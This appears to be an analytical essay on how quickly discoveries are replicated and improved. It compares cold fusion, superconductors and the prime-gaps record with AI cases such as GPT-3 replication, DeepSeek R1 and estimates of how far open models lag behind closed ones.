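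The decline doesn't fit the simplest epidemic model. Bennion and Neuton (1976), in *The Epidemiology of Research on “Anomalous Water”*, applied such a model to polywater and concluded that it needed refinement. In simple models, researchers leave a subject at a constant rate, which is probably one problem. Polywater publications fell by 57 per cent in 1972 and by 77 per cent in 1973, as you would expect if a refutation persuades many people to leave together. Cold fusion faded more slowly, with 96 publications in 1993 and 20 in 2001, because a committed group carried on.

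Bursts of this kind are fairly rare. Tabah (1996), in *Information Epidemics and the Growth of Physics*, plotted the monthly number of papers in each branch of physics from 1977 to 1987 and looked for months more than three standard deviations from the trend. Only four branches had a burst that he judged to be an information epidemic, and only the one in superconductivity led to lasting growth. The other three were not necessarily based on mistakes, since a real advance can also attract a short burst of papers, as the J/ψ particle did.

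Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh this evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the result is real / chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose that one in ten startling claims is real, and that a rush of papers follows 90 per cent of the real ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. A rush then raises the probability that a claim is real only from 10 to 14 per cent. If three independent laboratories agree on the size of the effect in 80 per cent of real cases and 2 per cent of false ones, their agreement raises the probability from 10 to 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the table suggests that a rush of papers is about as likely after a false claim as after a real one.

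### Signs that separated real from false

Agreement between laboratories was a much better guide. Laboratories agreed on the new superconductors and CRISPR within months, but not on cold fusion in its early years. Worledge admitted in *Technical Status of Cold Fusion* (1990) that independent groups still had no recipe for reproducible results. He was not a hostile critic, and he noted that many laboratories had reported positive findings. But far more had found nothing, and they were often just as experienced.

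In *Review of Cold Fusion*, Morrison (1990) noticed that some parts of the world reported only positive results and others only negative ones. Physics should not vary by region, so this pattern suggested that something about the experimenters explained the difference. He also found that most failed experiments had been sensitive enough to detect effects appreciably smaller than the ones some groups claimed, which made their negative results informative.

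Real effects, such as the high critical temperatures of 1987, also tended to grow as technique improved, whereas the signs of superconductivity in LK-99 faded. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023), the Indian laboratory's second attempt, used better starting materials and still found no superconductivity. In the purest crystals, even the suspicious drop in resistance disappeared.

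Others can repeat a result sooner if success is unmistakable. A laser either produces a beam or it doesn't. The main evidence for cold fusion was excess heat, which is the heat that came out of a cell minus the energy that went in. If 10 watts go in and the measurement of the heat is 5 per cent too high, the cell appears to produce half a watt of excess heat even if it produces none.

None of these signs is reliable in the first few weeks, because an early failure may only mean that the newcomers lack skill. TEA lasers were a real result, but they often failed. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work and gave up. Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work on cold fusion, argue that early failures led scientists to dismiss that subject too quickly. They cite reports from 1993 that excess heat appeared almost every time once the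 palladium had absorbed at least 0.85 atoms of deuterium per atom of metal, and never below that level. If those reports are right, many of the failed attempts had not reached it.

Experts can err in the other direction too, even when they have first-hand experience of a real breakthrough. In October 1989 the physicist Paul Chu, who had helped discover the 93 K superconductor, co-chaired a meeting on cold fusion. He and his co-chair said that neither faulty equipment nor human error could explain the effects.

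The argument that failed attempts lacked some necessary condition is reasonable in the first months of a new subject, but it gets weaker with each skilled group that tries and fails. TEA laser builders who failed could learn to build one by visiting a laboratory where the device worked. In 1990 cold fusion researchers still had no laboratory where visitors could learn to reproduce the result.

Outsiders can often check a new AI system's claimed performance within hours if the developer lets them use it. Finding out how the developer achieved it may take much longer. If the developer publishes nothing, its rivals are in much the same position as laser physicists outside Canada in 1969.

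## Adoption, replication and catch-up in AI

Since 2012, a published AI method has taken years to become standard, a particular model has taken two years to reproduce, and a rival has matched some of a leader's scores in four months. These lags measure different things, so the time a method takes to spread through thousands of university laboratories is a poor estimate of how long a leader could stay ahead.

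### How methods and models spread

The current rush into neural networks began with AlexNet, which a University of Toronto group built and used to win a 2012 contest in recognising objects in photographs, with a far lower error rate than its rivals. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numbers until its outputs fit the examples it is given. Most computer scientists had neglected deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, but most of the leading entrants in the 2013 contest used it. Switching cost little because the photographs were public and the Toronto group had trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for computer games.

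Language researchers moved later. In *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, Liang and Yu sorted papers from the main archive of language-processing research by topic, then compared each topic's share of a year's papers with its share in earlier years. They identify 2016, four years after AlexNet, as the turning point. From then on, language models and text generation gained share, while machine translation and grammatical analysis lost it. They connect the shift with the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. But Google researchers didn't publish the transformer until 2017, so something else, probably earlier neural networks, must have started the shift.

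Cao and Li (2026), in *Constructing BERT Models*, searched 477,718 AI papers and found 4,208 whose abstracts referred to BERT, an early transformer from Google, or one of its descendants. On average, these papers came out about three and a half years after BERT, which dates from 2018. The count understates how far transformers had spread, because many researchers used one without naming BERT in the abstract.

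Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured use more directly. The study covers 62 language models, all transformers, and 108,514 papers that cite them. Trišović used another language model to classify, from the sentences around the citations, whether the researchers had used the cited model in their own work or only mentioned it. They had used one in 22,504 papers, about a fifth of the total.

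Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. The peak came sooner for each later group of models:

| Year of release | Age of the models at peak use, in years |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 |

Trišović also estimated a peak for each model separately and fitted the equation

ln(time to peak) = *a* + *b* × (year of release).

The time a model took to reach peak use fell by 27 per cent with each later year of release, which corresponds to a *b* of about −0.31. At that rate, a model released four years after another reaches its peak in 28 per cent of the time. The period in which a model's use stays above half its peak shrank by 23 per cent a year. Year of release predicted both durations better than a model's size, design or openness did.

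The most recent figures are probably too low. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not have peaked when it was more than two years old, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. However, 57 of the 62 models had a clear peak, and the trend remained when Trišović changed the minimum age for including a model.

A model's use can peak early because something better replaces it, so a shorter time to peak does not show that scientists take up new methods faster. The replacement is usually another transformer, and transformers have now been standard for years even though individual models last only one or two years.

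### Reproducing GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in late 2022, Ben Cottier traced how long others took to build similar models.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, though it then held back the paper for about nine months. Meta's OPT-175B became the first successful replication of GPT-3 in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developers trained it from scratch with the same design and its scores came within 2 per cent of the original's.

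The seven-month figure is a better guide than the 23-month one to what rivals could do. Companies with the skill to copy GPT-3 usually preferred to build something larger or different, and Cottier found nine such models from before OPT-175B. The 23 months partly reflect how long it took before a capable group wanted an exact copy. The volunteer collective EleutherAI did want one, but failed because it could not get enough chips.

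By the time Meta succeeded, the job had become much cheaper:

| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (range 5 to 33) | $1.7 million (range 1.5 to 2.3) |
| Computing cost with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (range 15 to 130) | $6 million (range 4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Published advice and free software for training large models also made the work easier.

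Computing power was still the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that it cost 16 times as much as staff in an average project to build a similar model. The next obstacle was finding people who had trained large models before, though a larger computing budget could partly make up for a lack of them. With $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3, because that budget left no room for mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

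DeepMind and Google already had the money, staff and data, but in Cottier's view they didn't know that such a large model would be so useful. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software. He thought that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on how performance improves with scale, another group would have built a comparable model about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

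All these numbers are one researcher's estimates from nine case studies, and many are rough. The order of the obstacles only partly fits the laser case. Most people who wanted their own GPT-3 could read how it worked but didn't have the computers, whereas Collins's physicists could afford the parts and lacked the know-how.

The replication lag stops mattering if a model's developer lets outsiders download its parameters. Such a model is called "open-weight" or "open", while a closed model is available only through the developer's own service. Cottier calculated that someone with a good computer science degree and three months to prepare could run BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size, and produce 150 million words in a day for $240.

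### From o1 to R1

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained by trial and error to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. OpenAI showed what o1 could do but did not explain in detail how to build such a model.

On 20 January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model. That month, the research group Epoch AI published an analysis of how R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost (listed in its *Open-weight models*). The difference in training compute was smaller and less certain. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for R1 and, as a "speculative guesstimate", ten times as many for o1. Ho also warns that many claims exaggerated how cheap R1 was.

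DeepSeek could build R1 quickly because it started from V3, an ordinary language model that it had released less than a month earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and turning it into a reasoning model added only about a fifth more. Chemists who already owned a furnace in 1987 had a similar advantage.

DeepSeek made even cheaper copies of R1 by training smaller models on R1's written solutions to many problems, a technique usually called distillation. The table shows three of these models, all built on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME and MATH are tests of competition mathematics, and GPQA consists of hard science questions.

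| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small copy has about one twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1. It looks fairly close to R1 on MATH, but on AIME it solves just over a third as many problems.

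R1 may not have fully matched o1 in January 2025. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the 2026 edition, o1 scores 142.8 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2, a negligible difference. In an older edition, the January version scores about two and a half points below the May version. By this broader measure, DeepSeek took roughly eight months from the o1 preview to match o1, rather than four, although the uncertainty in the scores is larger than these differences.

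### Measuring how far the followers are behind

Epoch AI used the same index to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It did not count the closed model as clearly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

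The average lag was four months. It rises to six if the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on the main scores Kimi was more than five months behind. But the likely ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, and under the 5 per cent rule Kimi may count as having caught up, which would shorten its lag.

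Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is longer than the lag for open models, probably in part because American companies such as Meta made some of the best open models of those years.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It uses a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. The chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

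*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI (2026) rated models' abilities on a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

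Others have made similar comparisons with different scores. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days until an open model reaches an earlier top score. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

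Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have each looked at cyberattack skills alone, AISI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Date of estimate | Models and test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open models, broad index, average since 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
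| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five subjects | about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open models, broad index, average for January to May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (from Zhipu AI, China), broad index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Chinese open models | 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
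| September 2026 | Open models, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyberattack tasks | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The measured lag depends more on the choice of test than on the month. On broad indexes built largely from public tests, it has stayed at three or four months throughout 2026. AISI's cyber figure was lower than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The October figure comes from a different set of tests, so it does not show that the lag grew again.

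Opinion about the gap between Chinese and American AI has moved more than the estimates of it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). By late November opinion had shifted again, and Ahmed (2026) wrote of a possible nine-month lag in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

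These lags also depend on when they are measured. An open model's lag is shortest on the day of its release and grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Epoch AI averages the lag over this whole cycle, while yaroslavvb measures it on release day.

These lag estimates also measure only how long ago the leading models reached the followers' current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the backward-looking gap doesn't show how long open models would take to match it. If the leaders speed up, the followers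 can stay 3.4 months behind while the difference in ability grows.

### Why followers catch up, and why they stay behind

Learning that something is possible can be enough to make others try to replicate it. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. After o1 appeared, several companies built reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited information about how it worked.

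Published details save followers from repeating failed experiments. Cottier describes a "cascade" in which a private large model becomes easier to rebuild as other groups release data, smaller models and software. People who change employers also bring this kind of knowledge with them, including parts that nobody writes down.

These flows also help the leading companies, which can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read anyone else's and can usually pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

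Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, favours followers more clearly. Ho calculates that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1 into another model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on answers from its Claude models, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. By Ho's rough estimate, distillation lets a company get close to the leaders with several times less computing power. But it can't easily take a follower past them, and it doesn't work on models that outsiders aren't allowed to use.

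A severalfold advantage is not enough for followers to catch up if the leaders have ten times as much computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most of an AI company's computing goes on experiments, not on the final training run, so a company with less of it also tests fewer ideas. And a follower that fully understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a large model with it. DeepSeek partly avoided this delay with R1 because the base model was already trained.

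The shortage is worse in universities. Liang and Yu classed the top tenth of institutions by estimated resources as rich and the rest as poor. They measured how often papers from poorer teams cite richer teams' work because they use its methods, data or software. That share fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2022, and faster after 2016. Their estimate of resources is crude because it relies mostly on publication and citation counts. Still, the trend fits Cottier's finding that no university had built a model like GPT-3 on its own.

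Secrecy and American limits on selling advanced chips to China add to the delay. Ho expects the gap between the two countries to persist or grow over the next two or three years, and quotes the head of Zhipu as saying it may already be widening.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States by distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other means. The distinction matters for anyone who uses the lag to predict what would happen if the leaders slowed down. Suppose a follower has been four months behind for two years. If it did the work itself, it could draw level four months after the leader stopped. If it relied on copying the leader's newest model, it might stop soon after the leader did.

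### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro made it look about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate was eight months. The company had not invented its numbers, since CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek when it repeated one of the science tests. The difference came from the choice of tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
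|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest problems (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 71% |

Both models solved nearly all the mathematics problems, so those results can't be used to distinguish them. They differ most on the cybersecurity challenges and on the puzzles and programs that DeepSeek could not have practised on. Epoch AI likewise warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. It says its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

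Kimi K3 shows how uneven catching up can be. In July 2026 it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

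The official tests may overstate the lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The newest American models had also just made unusually large advances in cyberattacks, so the lag in that area may be longer than for most skills.

Another way to judge a model's ability is to see whether people use it for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did anything economically valuable with R1, despite the excitement of January 2025. By contrast, it says GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, and some companies may have avoided R1 because they distrusted Chinese software. But a rival that matches the leader's test scores after four months may take much longer to win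 over the leader's customers.

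## How much a single discovery adds, and how fast

Unlike publication counts, test scores and other performance records can show how much of an improvement came from the original discovery and how much from later work, if they have enough dated entries. In superconductivity, the first paper raised the record temperature by 12 K, and other groups added nearly 100 K over the next seven years. Two more records, one from mathematics and one from AI, are detailed enough to divide the same way.

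### The gap between primes

Prime numbers get further apart on average as they get larger. The twin prime conjecture is that there are nevertheless infinitely many pairs of primes 2 apart, such as 17 and 19. Before 2013, mathematicians could not prove this for any fixed distance, however large. That May, Yitang Zhang, who had published little for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart.

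The proof uses a pattern of *k* numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6. Adding *n* to each gives *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6. If at least two of these are prime for infinitely many values of *n*, then infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 6 apart. (The pattern 0, 2, 4 doesn't work, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3.) Nobody could prove this for a pattern of three numbers, but Zhang proved it for suitable patterns of 3.5 million numbers. He used one less than 70 million wide, so his bound on the gap was 70 million. Anyone could then lower the bound by making the proof work for a smaller *k*, or by finding a narrower pattern with the same *k*.

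*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes what happened next. Polymath is the pseudonym of a group of mathematicians who worked on the problem together on public blogs. The figure for February 2014 comes from Green's lecture notes, *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014).

| Date | Bound | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
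| One week later | 63,374,611 | A better value for one crude estimate |
| About ten days after that | 59,470,640 | A computer-assisted improvement to the pattern |
| Early June 2013 | about 280,000 | A reduction in *k* to 26,024 |
| End of June 2013 | below 7,000 | Improvements to every part of the proof |
| After three months | 4,680 | Better estimates of how primes are distributed |
| October 2013 | 600 | James Maynard's new method |
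| February 2014 | 252 | Refinements of Maynard's method |
| May 2014 | 246 | Further refinements |

Every reduction of the bound, down to 4,680, came from refining Zhang's proof. Terence Tao, who helped lead the group, recalled that the first gains came from reading only the first two pages of Zhang's paper, and that ten minutes' work might be enough to hold the world record for a while. The group then split the proof into five parts. When one team improved an estimate, the next team used it to reduce *k*, and another team looked up the narrowest pattern of that size. For several weeks they lowered the bound almost daily.

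By late summer they could find no more large improvements. Maynard, who had stayed away from the project to avoid competing with it, returned to an idea he had tried several months earlier for changing the sieve, the part of the proof that gives more weight to values of *n* likely to produce primes. His sieve considers the factors of each number in the pattern separately. With it he lowered the bound to 600 and no longer needed the new estimates of how primes are distributed, which had been the hardest part of Zhang's proof. Tao independently found much the same modification.

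Refinements of Zhang's proof lowered the bound by a factor of about 15,000, Maynard's idea by a factor of 7.8, and refinements of Maynard's method by a further factor of 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, where equal factors count equally, the two sets of refinements account for 84 per cent of the fall from 70 million to 246.

But these shares depend on the order of events. If Maynard had found his sieve before Zhang's proof, the first bound would have been 600, and nobody would have needed the 15,000-fold improvement. Polymath found it hard to combine the earlier estimates with the new sieve, and the proof of 246 doesn't use them. Maynard's sieve had made months of collective refinement largely unnecessary for this record, although the estimates still helped with related problems.

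The bound of 246 then stood for twelve years. In August 2026 Julia Stadlmann, working without AI, lowered it to 240. Her *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) notes that this is the smallest possible improvement, because the narrowest pattern of 50 numbers is 246 wide and the narrowest pattern of 49 is 240 wide. On 3 September Axiom Math announced a bound of 212. Anthropic announced 188 soon afterwards, and OpenAI announced 186 almost immediately after that. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, the bound of 212 built on Stadlmann's work, in which the technique was new rather than the number. If so, the first improvement to build on her work took three days.

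The OpenAI result was also a refinement. Its author, Weijie Su, said that it made fuller use of the existing sieve and so was not a major mathematical breakthrough (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*). An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had helped Su lower the bound on prime gaps from 246 to 188 fairly smoothly, and the last step to 186 took the most work. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported that the episode was controversial. Two days after the announcements, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete to be first with a new insight instead of a solution.

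A related record suggests that mathematicians had left some easy improvements unmade. Polymath had also shown that infinitely many intervals of length at most 398,130 contain three primes. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, lowered this bound to 31,140 by choosing a better function for Maynard's sieve, inspired by one that Maynard had used in 2013. A chatbot suggested a key part of the calculation. Another preprint soon lowered the bound to 20,370. A long plateau therefore doesn't prove that refinement has reached its limit, since most researchers may have stopped working on the problem.

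### Image recognition around 2012

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. The best entries had these error rates:

| Year | Error rate of the winner | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
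| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

(AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent in a version that used additional training images.)

Between 2010 and 2011, the error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points. In 2012, AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so it was about three years ahead of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) also found that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, and noted that the trend was very short. The trend used here comes from only the 2010 and 2011 contests, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

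The rate of progress changed more. Before AlexNet, the winning error rate fell by 9 per cent in a year, and from 2011 to 2015 it fell by an average of 39 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, AlexNet accounts for 23 per cent of the fall between 2011 and 2015, and its successors account for the rest. Some of those successors were more than refinements. The 2015 winner, from Microsoft, had a new design that lets signals skip layers, which allowed its developers to train a network with 152 layers.

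For prime gaps, the image contest and superconductors, the first version of the discovery was far from the best the idea allowed, and other people made large improvements within months or a few years. Further large gains usually needed another idea. But the discovery looks more impressive in some of these records than in others. Nobody can say how many years of progress Zhang's proof was worth, because there was no earlier bound to improve on.

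Nuclear weapons are an exception to this pattern. Over about a thousand years, chemists improved explosives from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so there was no weak early version for others to improve on.

### A search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technology jumps as it did with the bomb. It covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the speed of messages.

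When records came several years apart, the researchers subtracted the time between them from the years of progress the new record represented. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and the last record was 600. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

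AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, of which 39 were at least a hundred years. They appeared in 20 of the 38 trends. Many came from noisy or sparse records in which the next point could plausibly have been almost anywhere, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. Ten events passed this test and produced a jump of at least a century:

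| Event | Measure | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
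| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a bomb across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a bomb across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Critical temperature | 140 |

Few of these were sudden scientific discoveries. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years before 1919, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace argues that someone watching rockets could also have predicted the 1957 jump, because a ballistic missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all.

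Other big jumps depended on somebody wanting an extreme machine. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Other shipbuilders didn't rush to follow, and forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in cost per unit of explosive power. The assumed trend curve can matter just as much. If ship sizes were following a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

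AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32 per cent of these trends, but we can't infer from this how often ordinary technologies jump. The group looked for cases that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, partly by asking people to suggest them, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a base rate. It isn't a strict limit, because the group examined some trends over short periods and could have missed earlier jumps.

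Even in this sample, large robust jumps supplied only about 14 per cent of total progress on average, though they may also have affected later progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. Superconductivity fits the pattern, with faster progress for several years after the jump, but the pyramids do not, because their record height stood for nearly four thousand years.

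Neither of the two AI trends in the study, ImageNet scores and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, had a ten-year jump. The chess rating rose so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. Both trends track a single task with an organised competition, and two cases are too few to conclude much about AI in general.

### Hanson's citation test

Progress in chess was smooth, but Yudkowsky thought a result in the board game Go looked much more like his own view of AI progress than Hanson's. In 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Within three days of training, it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. Yudkowsky emphasised that the program had discarded "all the mighty human edifice of Go knowledge" and still improved very fast.

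Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should not change the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

The strength of that reply depends on what each side predicted. Suppose Hanson's view implies one advance of this size every 50 years and Yudkowsky's implies one every five. The chance of at least one in a given decade is 18 per cent on Hanson's view and 86 per cent on Yudkowsky's. Seeing at least one therefore multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by almost five, and seeing two or more multiplies them by about 34. These rates are invented, and the evidence is much weaker if both views allow for an occasional big advance in a narrow game.

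Yudkowsky also asked what could change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson answered in 2018 with a test that uses citations. It runs as follows:

1. A single AI project is likely to get far ahead only if AI progress is unusually lumpy.
2. Larger advances usually receive more citations than smaller ones.
3. A lumpier field should therefore have more unequal citations, with a few papers taking a larger share.
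4. Citations are about equally unequal in nearly every field.
5. So unless citations in AI turn out to be unusual, AI research is probably about as lumpy as other research.

The evidence for the fourth step goes back to a 2008 study by Filippo Radicchi and two colleagues. Fields differ in how much they cite, so the researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 10 gets the same score as one with 20 citations in a field that averages 2. After this adjustment, the scores in different fields had nearly the same distribution. It was roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve.

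On a lognormal curve, inequality depends only on *σ*, the standard deviation of those logarithms. The share of all citations that goes to the top fraction *q* of papers is

Φ(*σ* − *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the point that a fraction *q* of a standard bell curve lies above. For the top 1 per cent of papers, *z* is 2.33. If *σ* is 1.1, these papers receive 11 per cent of all citations. In a field with *σ* equal to 1.5 they would receive 20 per cent. Someone who thinks machine learning is exceptionally lumpy should expect its papers to look more like the second field.

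Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to look ordinary, but he gave no figures for them. He thought the data should already exist to test even the narrower claim that only machine learning was lumpy, and only in the past five years.

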